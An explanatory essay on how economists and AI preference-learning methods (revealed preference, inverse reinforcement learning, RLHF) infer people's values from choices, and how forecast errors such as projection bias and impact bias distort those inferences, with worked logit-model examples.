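# Inferring what people value from their choices when they mispredict what they will enjoy

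## How values are inferred from choices, and where forecasts enter

A hungry diner orders a starter, a main course and a dessert. By the time the dessert comes she is full, and she leaves most of it. The menu was accurate, and she ordered what she intended to. But she had to guess at the start of the meal how much she would enjoy the dessert at the end, and she overestimated. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) give this example in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, along with that of people who plan a summer holiday in the cold of winter and choose somewhere too hot.

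Suppose the restaurant takes orders through an app whose designers want to learn what each customer likes. The app records what the diner ordered but not what she left on her plate. If the designers treat the order as evidence of what she enjoys, they will conclude that she gets a lot of pleasure from dessert after two other courses, and they will offer her more of it.

Economists have inferred what people value from their purchases since the 1930s. Designers of AI systems now do the same from clicks, demonstrations and ratings. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that the resulting algorithms fail to reflect what users prefer whenever psychological biases shape what users do. In both fields, the inferences are only as reliable as the assumed link between what people value and what they choose. When people choose ahead of time, that link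 depends partly on their forecast of how the outcome will feel.

### Reading values off choices

Economists call their version of the method revealed preference. In an article from Caltech, the economist Kirby Nielsen gives the example of a shopper who picks apples instead of oranges. Economists conclude from this choice that she prefers apples. Nielsen says it sounds crazy to tell the shopper that she made a mistake and really prefers oranges. Doing so also creates a problem for economists, who then need evidence other than choices.

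The counterpart in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Ordinarily an engineer writes the reward function and a system learns behaviour that scores highly on it. In IRL the engineer starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as inferring an agent's objective from its actions, and say that it corresponds roughly to revealed preference. They also point out that some users of IRL only want a machine to copy a skill, so it hardly matters to them whether the inferred reward function matches the demonstrator's actual objective. The match matters a great deal when the aim is to learn what the demonstrator values.

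The idea goes back to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 how to recover an objective from behaviour that is optimal for it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea from Kalman's question to IRL, and then to researchers' use, influenced by economics, of people's comparisons between two ways of doing a task as further evidence.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, also usually relies on comparisons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes the two traditional steps, in which developers fit a reward function to people's preferences between outputs and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly on it. A rater who prefers one holiday itinerary to another has usually taken neither trip, so her rating depends on a guess about enjoyment,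 as the diner's order did.

All of these are one kind of inference, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) formalise in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* by treating each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, including options that the person never sees laid out. Someone who compares two robot movements chooses between those two. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses one way of doing it out of all the ways open to her. On this view, even a person who hits the off switch has chosen a halted robot over whatever it was about to do next.

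To learn from such choices, the analyst first needs a rule for how a person with given values would choose. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls this a forward model. The analyst then uses the rule to work backwards from the observed choices to the values that would make them likely. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to reading sonar. A submarine commander observes only how long sound takes to return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. Interpreting behaviour requires psychology in the same way, but people try to do without it because the meaning of clicks and purchases seems obvious.

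### The logit choice model

Skalse and Abate list three forward models that underlie most IRL algorithms. The one that matters most here is the logit choice model, which machine learning researchers call Boltzmann-rational choice. In this model people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. For two options A and B the rule is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when she could have had B. uA and uB measure how good A and B are to her, in whatever sense of "good" drives her choice. exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Only the difference between uA and uB matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If they are equal, she picks A half the time. If uA is higher by 1, she picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%.

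To run the rule backwards, the analyst solves it for the gap:

uA − uB = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is short for P(A over B) and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that over many evenings the diner orders cake instead of fruit three times in four. Then P / (1 − P) is 3, and the gap in favour of cake is about 1.1. That figure is an inferred value, and it rests on nothing except a frequency and the assumed rule.

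Jeon and colleagues use a more general version that allows any number of options and multiplies the rewards by a coefficient β (beta), which sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time. The formula above is the case with two options and β = 1. They justify the exponential shape as the most random pattern of choice that still earns, on average, a reward within a fixed margin of the best one available. In their setting a robot seldom has enough choices to compute a frequency. It begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice, so that reward functions that made the choice likely become more probable. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same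 rule to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

### Decision, predicted and experienced utility

The u in the formula can mean more than one thing. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separated the meanings that economists had combined under the word "utility". Decision utility is the value of an option to a person, inferred from her choices on the assumption that they maximise value. Experienced utility is how good the outcome feels when she lives through it, which is close to what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Predicted utility is how good she expects, when choosing, that the outcome will feel.

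The forecast error is predicted utility minus experienced utility for the same outcome. If the diner expects her enjoyment of the dessert to be 8 out of 10 and it turns out to be 3, her forecast error is +5.

Kahneman and colleagues use the story of a patient with profound amnesia and two toasters to show how far decision utility and experienced utility can differ. One toaster gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten, and he is again indifferent between the two. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility. An observer who recorded his choices at a thousand breakfasts, but never saw his reactions, would infer that he does not mind the shocks.

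Kahneman and colleagues report two standard arguments economists have given for leaving out experienced utility. The first is that nobody can observe or measure it. The second is that nobody needs to, because rational people who want the best experience will choose it, and their choices will then contain all the information required. The second argument depends on two claims: that people choose what they expect to enjoy most, and that they are right about what they will enjoy. The diner chose what she expected to enjoy most, but her forecast was wrong.

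When a person chooses ahead of time based on a forecast of how she will feel, the utility gap that an analyst recovers from the logit formula is a gap in predicted utility. The data don't record the experience itself, which comes later. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, a single reward function both drives the person's choice and defines what the robot should pursue. They include no separate term for her forecast, so a mistaken forecast ends up inside the inferred reward. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of how people choose and how they actually choose. Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains.

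People also choose things for reasons other than how they will feel, so it remains disputed whether the analyst should try to recover experienced utility.

### Other errors that look the same

Even if the app's designers find out that the dessert went back half eaten, they don't know what went wrong. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes mistakes as actions that people would not take if they could fully assess all the relevant consequences. A wrong forecast of enjoyment fits that description, but so do other errors that require different corrections.

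A person can be wrong about the facts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. Perhaps she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. She may have known exactly how much she would enjoy the noodles and been wrong only about whether she could get them. Learning that the shop was closed would have corrected her mistake, whereas the diner already had all the relevant information.

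An analyst who overlooks a person's false belief will misread their goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a paper on separating goals from beliefs, mathematically analyzes a learner that ignores the difference. In one grid example, the inferred reward function assigns a high reward to stepping left from the leftmost cell, even though that step leads nowhere and carries a negative reward. The person's false belief about the grid appears as a preference for that step, and even unlimited data would not correct the error.

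The toaster story is closer to this kind of error than it first appears. A warning each morning would be enough to get the patient to use the safe toaster, because he can presumably judge well enough how a shock would feel. The story shows that decision utility and experienced utility can differ, but it is not a clean case of mispredicted enjoyment.

Weak self-control is another possibility. Evans and colleagues describe Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. They explain her choice by hyperbolic discounting, which gives disproportionate weight to immediate rewards. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice wrongly predicts what she will do, because she doesn't foresee giving in. But she may still accurately forecast how the cafe meal would feel and how the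 donut will feel, both as she eats it and an hour later.

Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish changing preferences from mispredicted enjoyment by whether the person can be aware of the problem. Someone whose preferences actually change as temptation comes near can be fully aware of this and plan to avoid the temptation, but someone who mispredicts her own enjoyment can't be aware of the error while she is making it, or she would correct the forecast. They concede, however, that a person can know she tends to overbuy when hungry and refuse to shop on an empty stomach, even though she would still misjudge each purchase if she went. An observer therefore can't tell from precautions alone which problem a person has.

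People also make slips, as when a diner means to order coffee but taps the line below it. Dembo, in an economics job-market paper, models such a person as a rational chooser who makes random errors in carrying out her choices. The logit model already allows for these slips, because it gives the worse option some chance of being picked. If the slips run in no particular direction, they tend to cancel out over many orders.

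Forecast errors may not cancel out. If the diner is always hungry when ordering, the error goes in the same direction every evening, and more orders only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number. Lowering β doesn't help much, because it allows for erratic ordering but can't represent a diner who consistently orders too much. Kleinberg and colleagues make the general point that more data can improve predictions of what people will do without making it clearer what they want.

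The line between a factual error and a forecast error is not always sharp. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that a person correctly predicts her future condition, such as being full, but underestimates how much it will change her enjoyment. One could instead assume that she knows how being full affects the appeal of dessert but misjudges how full she will be, which would be a factual error about herself. They say this change would make little difference to their model. The distinction is clearest when the fact is about something outside the person, such as whether a shop is closed.

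### Projection bias and impact bias

Forecasts of enjoyment can also be wrong in systematic ways. One is projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. Loewenstein and colleagues say that people usually predict the direction of the change correctly but underestimate its size. A hungry diner, for example, knows that she will be less hungry by dessert but underestimates how much this will reduce her enjoyment of it. Economists use the word "state" for a condition such as hunger, weather or habit that changes how much a person enjoys something. Projection bias matters when a person chooses in one state and experiences the outcome in another. Loewenstein and colleagues model her predicted utility as a weighted average of how much she would enjoy the outcome in the future state and in the present one.

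Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. For example, a man who is up for promotion may correctly expect that a refusal would upset him, but think he would be upset for a year when it would only be a month. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, name two sources of systematic error that would produce this pattern. People underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they happen to be thinking about.

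Impact bias and projection bias overlap, because being used to something is itself a state. A woman about to move into a larger house shows both when she judges it as someone who is not yet used to it and so expects the pleasure to last longer than it will. Impact bias by definition means expecting too much feeling, whether good or bad, but projection bias can produce an error in either direction, and the direction can depend on the person's state when she chooses. A shopper who has just had lunch underrates how much she will want tomorrow's dinner, and someone new to coffee may underrate how much she will come to like it.

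## Deciding what the inference should recover

A gap between what people choose and what they enjoy is an error only if they chose for the sake of enjoyment. Suppose a woman has two job offers that differ only in hours and pay. One pays $80,000 a year and lets her sleep about seven and a half hours on a work night. The other pays $140,000, but she would work unusual hours and sleep less. She takes the better-paid job, and a year later she is tired and enjoys her days less than she would have in the other one. Perhaps she underestimated how bad it feels to be tired all the time, or perhaps she knew and took the job to pay for her daughter's education.

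If she underestimated how tired she would be, an analyst who infers her values from her choice should correct for the forecast error. If she knew how tired she would be, the same correction would replace her aims with the analyst's. So the analyst has to decide what the inference should recover before deciding how to correct it. The target could be her enjoyment or the preferences she would have if her forecasts were accurate. It could also be her choices themselves, if she understood what she was choosing.

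### Experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argued for experienced utility in *Back to Bentham*. People can report how they feel during an experience, so researchers can measure its quality without looking at choices, and then test whether people choose what is best for them. Economists who define utility by choice can't test this, because they count whatever a person picks as best for her. In *Utility Maximization and Experienced Utility*, Kahneman and Thaler (2006) describe conditions in which people are likely to choose something other than what is best for them. Some of these conditions are the sources of projection bias and impact bias, and another is a faulty memory of how earlier experiences felt.

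The argument is most convincing when the choice affects little besides how the person feels. The diner orders dessert because she expects to enjoy it, so if she doesn't enjoy it, the order has failed by her own standard.

Counting only people's feelings is less convincing when they care about other things too. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, give the example of Norman, who pays an extra $100 in tax towards relief for flood victims. He would gladly have given the money, but he never hears about the flood and assumes that the government is wasting it. The tax makes him worse off if only feelings count, because all he gets from it is annoyance, but better off if it counts whether the world is as he would like it to be. Bernheim and Taubinsky find neither answer satisfactory. They would use Norman's own preferences to weigh his state of mind against the facts,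 but they admit that this is hard to do in practice. An interviewer can't easily ask Norman how he feels about being deluded without ending the delusion.

It is also unclear what people mean when they report their happiness. Bernheim (2016) imagines a party guest, Norma, who says she would be happier drinking wine than soda but drinks soda because she has to drive home. Her idea of "happy" leaves out the drive, which matters a great deal to her. Asking about "life satisfaction" instead might lead her to take the drive into account, but Bernheim points out that it wouldn't ensure that she weighs it against the pleasure of the wine as she does when choosing.

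Bernheim also suspects that colostomy patients have adjusted their use of the happiness scale to a new normal. They report being about as happy as everyone else, although most people say they would be extremely unhappy if they needed a colostomy. That gap looks like a large forecast error, but patients are often willing to pay large sums to have the procedure reversed. They may also be reluctant to admit sadness. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although such ratings were common when people described a time in the past.

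The patients' willingness to pay is inconclusive because it also rests on a forecast, and they may overestimate how much happier a reversal would make them. But it shows that a difference between predicted and reported happiness need not be a forecast error of the same size.

People also differ in how much happiness they want. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of participants thought it ideal to be happy rather than unhappy, and more than 70% wanted to be happier than they were. But the ideal level varied between cultures and tended to be highest in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) ones. A system that maximised happiness could therefore push some people past the level they consider ideal.

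### Preferences with accurate forecasts

Another approach is to ask what a person would want if she knew better. This respects aims such as paying for a daughter's education, without treating every choice as correct. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

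In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton adds a step by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton uses the informed Lonnie's advice because the informed Lonnie's wishes for himself might be a poor guide for the actual Lonnie. For example, someone who already knew everything about a city would have no use for a guidebook but could still recommend one to a visitor.

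To deal with mispredicted enjoyment, an analyst needs only a small part of this idealisation. The woman with the job offers only has to know how each job would feel. In Bernheim and Taubinsky's example, Norman picks a sour apple over a pear because he wrongly believes that the apple is sweet. Some philosophers would say that he prefers the sour apple, since he chose it. An economist would say that he prefers a sweet apple to a pear and has a false belief about this apple. In the same way, the analyst can keep the woman's preferences as they are and replace only her forecast.

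But nobody can observe the better-informed person. Giving the woman a number for her future tiredness may not be enough, because she might not grasp what the number means until she has lived that way for months. By then she may also care less about money. The analyst would have to separate what she learned about the job from how the job changed her, and couldn't do so from her new preferences alone.

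### Choice as the standard

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, defines welfare directly in terms of choice and offers several possible justifications. Choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or people's choices may deserve respect for their own sake.

In the 2016 article, Bernheim also argues that a policy maker choosing for Norma needs an overall judgement about which option would be best for her. Norma makes the same kind of judgement when she chooses for herself. She weighs the many sides of her experience in order to pick an option, whereas in a happiness survey she weighs them in order to choose words. Bernheim therefore thinks that her choices are the better guide, and that survey answers are useful mainly for predicting what she would choose.

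This doesn't commit Bernheim to accepting every choice. He distinguishes direct judgements about things people want for their own sake from indirect judgements about the means of getting them. For example, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she takes it. Her indirect judgement about the boxes is poor, but her direct judgement about fruit is sound. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found faults only in indirect judgements.

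If Norma wants fruit for the feelings it gives her, then the fruit is also a means to an end, and she can be wrong about how it will make her feel. Bernheim's own example is commuting. People who misjudge how they will feel about a long commute may choose the wrong place to live, and their reported well-being could help predict where they would have chosen to live if they had predicted those feelings correctly.

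Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if the person understood her options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and if she would choose something else in a setting where she didn't misunderstand them. Under a rule he developed with Antonio Rangel, the analyst sets mistaken choices aside and relies on the rest.

The diner's choice fits this definition because she has eaten dessert on a full stomach many times, so she had the information and failed to use it. The woman with the job offers may never have worked unusual hours. If she hasn't, she had no information for her forecast to conflict with, so a strict reading of the definition wouldn't count her choice as a mistake, even if she would reverse it on learning how the job feels. The commuting example suggests that Bernheim doesn't intend such a strict reading, because some people who misjudge a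 long commute have presumably never had one.

Even when people accurately forecast what they will enjoy, their choices can be an imperfect guide for someone choosing on their behalf. In his 2008 paper, Bernheim describes a man who can split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. He splits it because keeping everything would make him feel guilty. He might be happier still if somebody else gave him the whole prize, since he wouldn't feel guilty about a decision he didn't make. But he can't reveal this by asking for the whole prize, because asking would make him responsible for the outcome. A system that learned from his choices would therefore always split the prize.

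### Choosing against predicted happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) used surveys to study how often people knowingly choose something they don't expect to make them happiest. They described hypothetical situations with two options each, and asked respondents which option they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being. In the scenario about sleep and income, the options were two job offers, at $80,000 and $140,000.

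Respondents usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. But Benjamin and colleagues also found systematic reversals, in which people said they would choose the other option. Respondents' predictions about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to explain their choices, even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being.

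The woman can choose the job she expects to enjoy less without making a forecast error. Suppose she expects to rate her enjoyment of a typical day 7 out of 10 in the $80,000 job and 6 in the $140,000 job. She takes the $140,000 job, and her days turn out to be a 6. If the other job would have been a 7, both forecasts were correct. An analyst who assumes that she chose whatever she expected to enjoy most would conclude that she expected to enjoy the $140,000 job more. On discovering that she enjoys it less than she would have enjoyed the other job, the analyst would wrongly infer a forecast error. To avoid this mistake, the analyst needs to know what she predicted as well as what she chose and how it felt.

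The surveys don't show how often this happens in real life. The choices were hypothetical, and Bernheim notes that such choices correlate strongly with real ones but have systematic biases. Some of the reversals may also come from a narrow reading of the question, like Norma's understanding of "happy" at the party. Respondents didn't go on to experience the options, so the surveys don't show whether their predictions were accurate. But the surveys do show that many people, when asked, distinguish between what they would choose and what would make them happiest, so an analyst who equates the two assumes something that some people would reject.

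### The inner rational agent

Correcting someone's preferences makes sense only if definite preferences remain once the errors are removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that they do in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). "Preference purification", a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that economists who do this picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists describe the shell's faults at length but don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

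One example discussed by Infante and colleagues comes close to projection bias. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of ordering seems a poor reason to want different food a week later. But as Infante and colleagues point out, this doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right choice.

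If the target is experienced utility, the analyst could wait a week and find out which snack the workers enjoy more. Infante and colleagues warn that this won't always help, because people's judgements of their own happiness also change with what they are paying attention to.

Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If reasoning shows that one option is better, he would choose it wherever it stood. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against pleasure, and SuperReasoner could then follow his inclination and take whatever was at the front, as Joe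 does, without making any error of reasoning. One could insist that he settle on a fixed preference, but he might have to do so arbitrarily, and it would make little sense to call the result Joe's hidden preference.

This matters for forecasts because SuperReasoner already has perfect ones. He knows what each option will be like, but his forecasts don't determine how to trade one kind of benefit against another.

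Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, it is reasonable to assume that customers want to pay less, so those who pick a more expensive tariff have chosen wrongly. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but Infante and colleagues see no similar ranking for apples and Mars bars.

Bernheim agrees with much of this. He calls true preferences a fiction, and thinks that people combine their feelings into an overall judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question. He also doesn't require the remaining choices to be consistent. If a person would pay $3 for something in one setting and $5 in another, and understands what she is buying in both, he concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. According to Sugden's 2021 response to critics, Bernheim replies that he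 needs no inner rational agent, because he corrects only errors of fact or logic and never a person's view of what matters to her.

Sugden answers that Bernheim still has to reconstruct reasoning that never took place. He concedes that this is harmless for Norma, who has only forgotten what is in her boxes, but he objects to a study of financial education by Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi. Bernheim illustrates its method with two investments. One invests $10 at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 in 15 days. They are worth the same, apart from rounding. If someone values them differently and fails a test on compound interest, the researchers disregard her valuation of the one described by its interest rate. Sugden replies that a rate of return and a final sum are two ways of describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. He doubts that people untrained in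 finance work out a cash flow and then separately decide how much they mind waiting. If they don't, the analyst can't infer a mistaken belief about the cash flow from their valuation.

The same question arises for forecasts of enjoyment. If the diner expected the dessert to be wonderful, she had a false belief, much like Norma's about the yellow box. But she may have ordered it just because it sounded good, without predicting anything. She could still give an interviewer a predicted rating, but that prediction might have played no part in her order. The case for correcting a choice is therefore stronger when there is evidence that a forecast influenced it.

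Thoma (2021) defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach by reinterpreting it. According to Sugden, Thoma takes a person's underlying preferences to be the ones they would reach through ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current interests. This brings the approach close to Harsanyi's. Sugden objects that a person's sense of what matters to them may shift with momentary cues, just as their choice of snack does. If so, better reasoning would start from a different sense of what matters each time.

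### Preferences as a target for AI systems

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether designers of AI systems should aim at preferences at all. They argue that a preference ordering leaves out much of the content of human values. The woman might take the $140,000 job out of duty to her daughter or to impress her neighbours. She would rank the two jobs the same way in either case, but the two reasons would call for different advice if her daughter won a scholarship. They also argue that some values may have no common measure, so assigning each outcome a single number can misrepresent a person who has no settled rate of exchange between family and career. SuperReasoner in the cafeteria may be in that position. And expected utility theory, which many designers take as their standard of rationality, doesn't specify which preferences are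 acceptable.

They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. On this view, an assistant that helps people look for work might have a duty to warn the woman about how unusual hours affect sleep. It wouldn't need to work out her true preferences and steer her towards the job that satisfies them.

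Forecast errors still matter under the proposal. The people negotiating the standards have to decide what the assistant should do when a user seems likely to regret a choice, and they will be relying on forecasts of their own. A standard of conduct for assistants is also little help to an economist who has to put a value on a policy.

### Would she choose differently?

To tell whether a forecast error matters, we can ask whether the person would change her choice if she learned that the forecast was wrong. Regret alone isn't enough. In Bernheim's example, Norma opens the yellow box. If she says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may simply have changed her mind. If she says she thought there were bananas inside, and would have picked the red box had she remembered the pears, she has connected her choice to a specific false belief.

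Suppose the woman expected her enjoyment of a typical day to be 7 out of 10 in the $140,000 job and 6 in the $80,000 job. She took the $140,000 job, and her actual enjoyment is 4. In the other job it would have been 6, as she expected. Her forecast error for the job she took is +3 (7 minus 4). An interviewer asks whether she would still have taken it if she had known how much she would enjoy it.

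She might say no, because she had thought she would get used to the hours. The $80,000 job is then the better choice under every target. She would have enjoyed it more, she would have preferred it if her forecast had been accurate, and Bernheim would set aside her original choice as a mistake, at least on the looser reading of his definition.

She might instead say yes, because the money pays for her daughter's education. An analyst who wants to recover experienced utility still concludes that the $80,000 job was better for her, while one who wants her informed preferences or informed choices concludes that the $140,000 job was better. Her forecast error didn't change which job she took, but it could still distort an estimate of how much she values that job. Had she known how tired she would be, she might have required at least $130,000 to take it, rather than the $100,000 she would have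 accepted before. So the interviewer should also ask at what salary she would have switched.

She might also give different answers on different days, saying yes after a talk with her daughter and no after a bad night. The $80,000 job still has the higher experienced utility, if the ratings are reliable. Bernheim would check whether she had understood the situation on both days, and if she had, he would rank neither job above the other. An analyst looking for her informed preference can keep questioning her, but if Infante and colleagues are right, she may not have one.

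## How a wrong forecast distorts the inferred values

When people choose the option they expect to enjoy most, the difference in value that an analyst infers from the logit formula equals the true difference in enjoyment between the two options, plus the forecast error for the first, minus the forecast error for the second.

Equal errors therefore cancel. If the hungry diner overestimates cake and cheese by 5 points each, her orders still show which she enjoys more. But they don't reliably show whether she would have been better off with neither, because she doesn't overestimate skipping dessert by the same amount.

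### The projection-bias formula

Loewenstein and colleagues write a person's enjoyment as u(c, s), where c is what she consumes and s is her state at the time. Someone who is now in state s′ and wants to know how much she will enjoy c in state s makes this forecast:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The first term contains her true future enjoyment, and the second contains what her enjoyment would be in her present state. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. She forecasts correctly when α = 0, expects her future tastes to be the same as her present ones when α = 1, and allows for only some of the change when α is in between.

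Suppose cake is worth 9 to the diner when she is hungry and 3 when she is full. While hungry, she predicts that cake eaten when full will be worth 3 if her α is 0, 6 if it is 0.5, and 9 if it is 1. If she predicts 8, her α is 5/6.

Her forecast error is therefore α × (u(c, s′) − u(c, s)). It is zero when she chooses and consumes in the same state, and it grows with the difference the state makes to her utility.

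Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single α is too restrictive as a general definition. It implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at predicting her tastes when thirsty and her tastes when addicted. It also rules out a person who predicts her tastes well when she is full and will later be hungry, but badly when she is hungry and will later be full.

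### A reversed ranking

Consider a person who chooses between two meals, A and B, while hungry, and will eat after she has had a snack. In her present state A beats B by 2. In the future state A loses to B by 1. Her α is 0.4, a value picked for illustration; economists estimate α by comparing choices that people make in different states. Her predicted gap is:

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

Under the logit formula, she picks A about 55% of the time, compared with about 27% if her forecast were accurate. A learner that ignores the forecast error and applies the formula in reverse to the 55% infers that A is better by 0.2, when B is actually better by 1.

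More data only makes the learner more confident. Suppose it begins with even odds between two hypotheses, that A is better by 0.2 and that B is better by 0.2. After 100 choices, 55 of them for A, the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of A. After 1,000 choices with the same proportion, they are nearly 500 million to 1. The learner has measured her predicted utility very precisely, but more choices made in the same state won't move its estimate towards the utility she experiences. Evans and colleagues warn of the same danger whenever an analyst treats a systematic bias as random error: if a person repeatedly fails to choose the option she prefers, the analyst may conclude that she doesn't prefer it.

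The learner can also leave her worse off than her own mistaken choices did. When she chose for herself, she had meal A 55% of the time and the better meal, B, the other 45%, so she lost an average of 0.55 per meal compared with always having B. If the learner infers that A is better and always serves it, she loses 1 per meal.

In this example, the ranking reverses once α exceeds one third. If α were 0.2, the predicted gap would be −0.4, and the learner would correctly conclude that B is better but underestimate by how much. A bias of a given strength therefore does the most harm when the true gap is small and the present state strongly favors the other option. Someone who forecasts perfectly and truly likes A better by 0.2 would also choose A 55% of the time, so the learner can't tell from choices alone whether a person's forecasts are biased.

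Projection bias can also hide a feature of people's tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues model a person who gets used to whatever she spends, so that each year she enjoys only the amount by which her spending exceeds what she is used to. If she starts with modest habits and foresees that she will get used to spending more, she will spend little at first and more each year. With full projection bias (α = 1), she plans to spend the same amount every year, as she would if she formed no habits. An analyst who assumed good forecasts would infer from her level spending that she doesn't get used to things.

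Loewenstein and colleagues think something like this may have happened when Dynan looked for habit formation in households' food spending and found none. They suggest that people may have habits but fail to plan for them. But we would expect the same result if people didn't form habits over food, so Dynan's result can't confirm their explanation.

### Exaggerated feelings

Impact bias distorts the inferred values even if the person is in an ordinary state when she chooses, because she expects events to affect her more than they will.

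If she exaggerates everything by the same factor, her ranking of the options doesn't change. Doubling every predicted utility doubles the gaps between options but doesn't change their signs. In the logit model, she then behaves just like a person with accurate forecasts and a β twice as high, who picks the better option more reliably. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when a learner assumes the wrong value for how reliably an expert chooses, the effect is the same as multiplying the expert's reward function by a constant, and it treats this error as one of the milder ways for a model of an expert to be wrong.

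The sizes of the inferred values can still mislead. For example, one woman may expect to feel everything twice as strongly as she will, while a man forecasts his feelings accurately. An analyst who compares them will think that she has twice as much at stake as he does, even if they enjoy everything equally. If the analyst is deciding who should get the last place on a trip, the woman will have an unfair advantage.

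Exaggerating one effect more than another can reverse a trade-off. Suppose a woman is considering a move to a larger house with a longer commute. The house would add 1 to her utility and the commute would subtract 1.5, so moving would leave her worse off by 0.5. She forecasts the commute correctly but doubles the effect of the house. Her predicted gain from moving is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, and the logit model gives a 62% chance that she moves, compared with 38% if her forecasts were accurate. If she had doubled both effects, her predicted gain would have been 2 − 3 = −1, and she would have been even more likely to stay than with accurate forecasts.

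A learner that observes many people like her choosing among houses and commutes will infer that such a house is worth 2. It will then recommend the house to someone who would lose 1.8 from the commute, leaving that person worse off by 0.8, because the house adds only 1. The learner makes this mistake even with a combination it has never seen, because it has inferred the wrong tradeoff between houses and commutes.

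People seem to exaggerate some things more than others. Loewenstein and colleagues open their article with a passage from Adam Smith, who wrote that greedy people overrate the difference between poverty and riches, while ambitious people overrate the difference between a private and a public station. If Smith is right, both would misjudge how much money is worth giving up for status, but in opposite directions.

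Noise may produce the opposite error. Loewenstein and colleagues mention studies in which people expected to get used to noise but became more irritated by it over time. This is the only example they know of that might contradict their claim that people correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change. Someone buying a large house beside a busy road could then overestimate the pleasure of the extra rooms and underestimate the annoyance of the traffic, and both mistakes would push her towards buying.

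### Buying on the best day

Forecast errors don't average out in records of what people buy, even when the forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. Loewenstein and colleagues show why, using a model of durable goods, things like tents that people use over a long time.

In their model, a buyer's daily enjoyment of the good varies randomly around an average. She can't use the good on the day she buys it, so her feelings that day shouldn't affect her decision. But with projection bias, she expects the coming days to resemble today more than they will. If the good lasts D days, she overestimates its total value by α × D × (today's value − average value). When today's value is below average, she underestimates the total.

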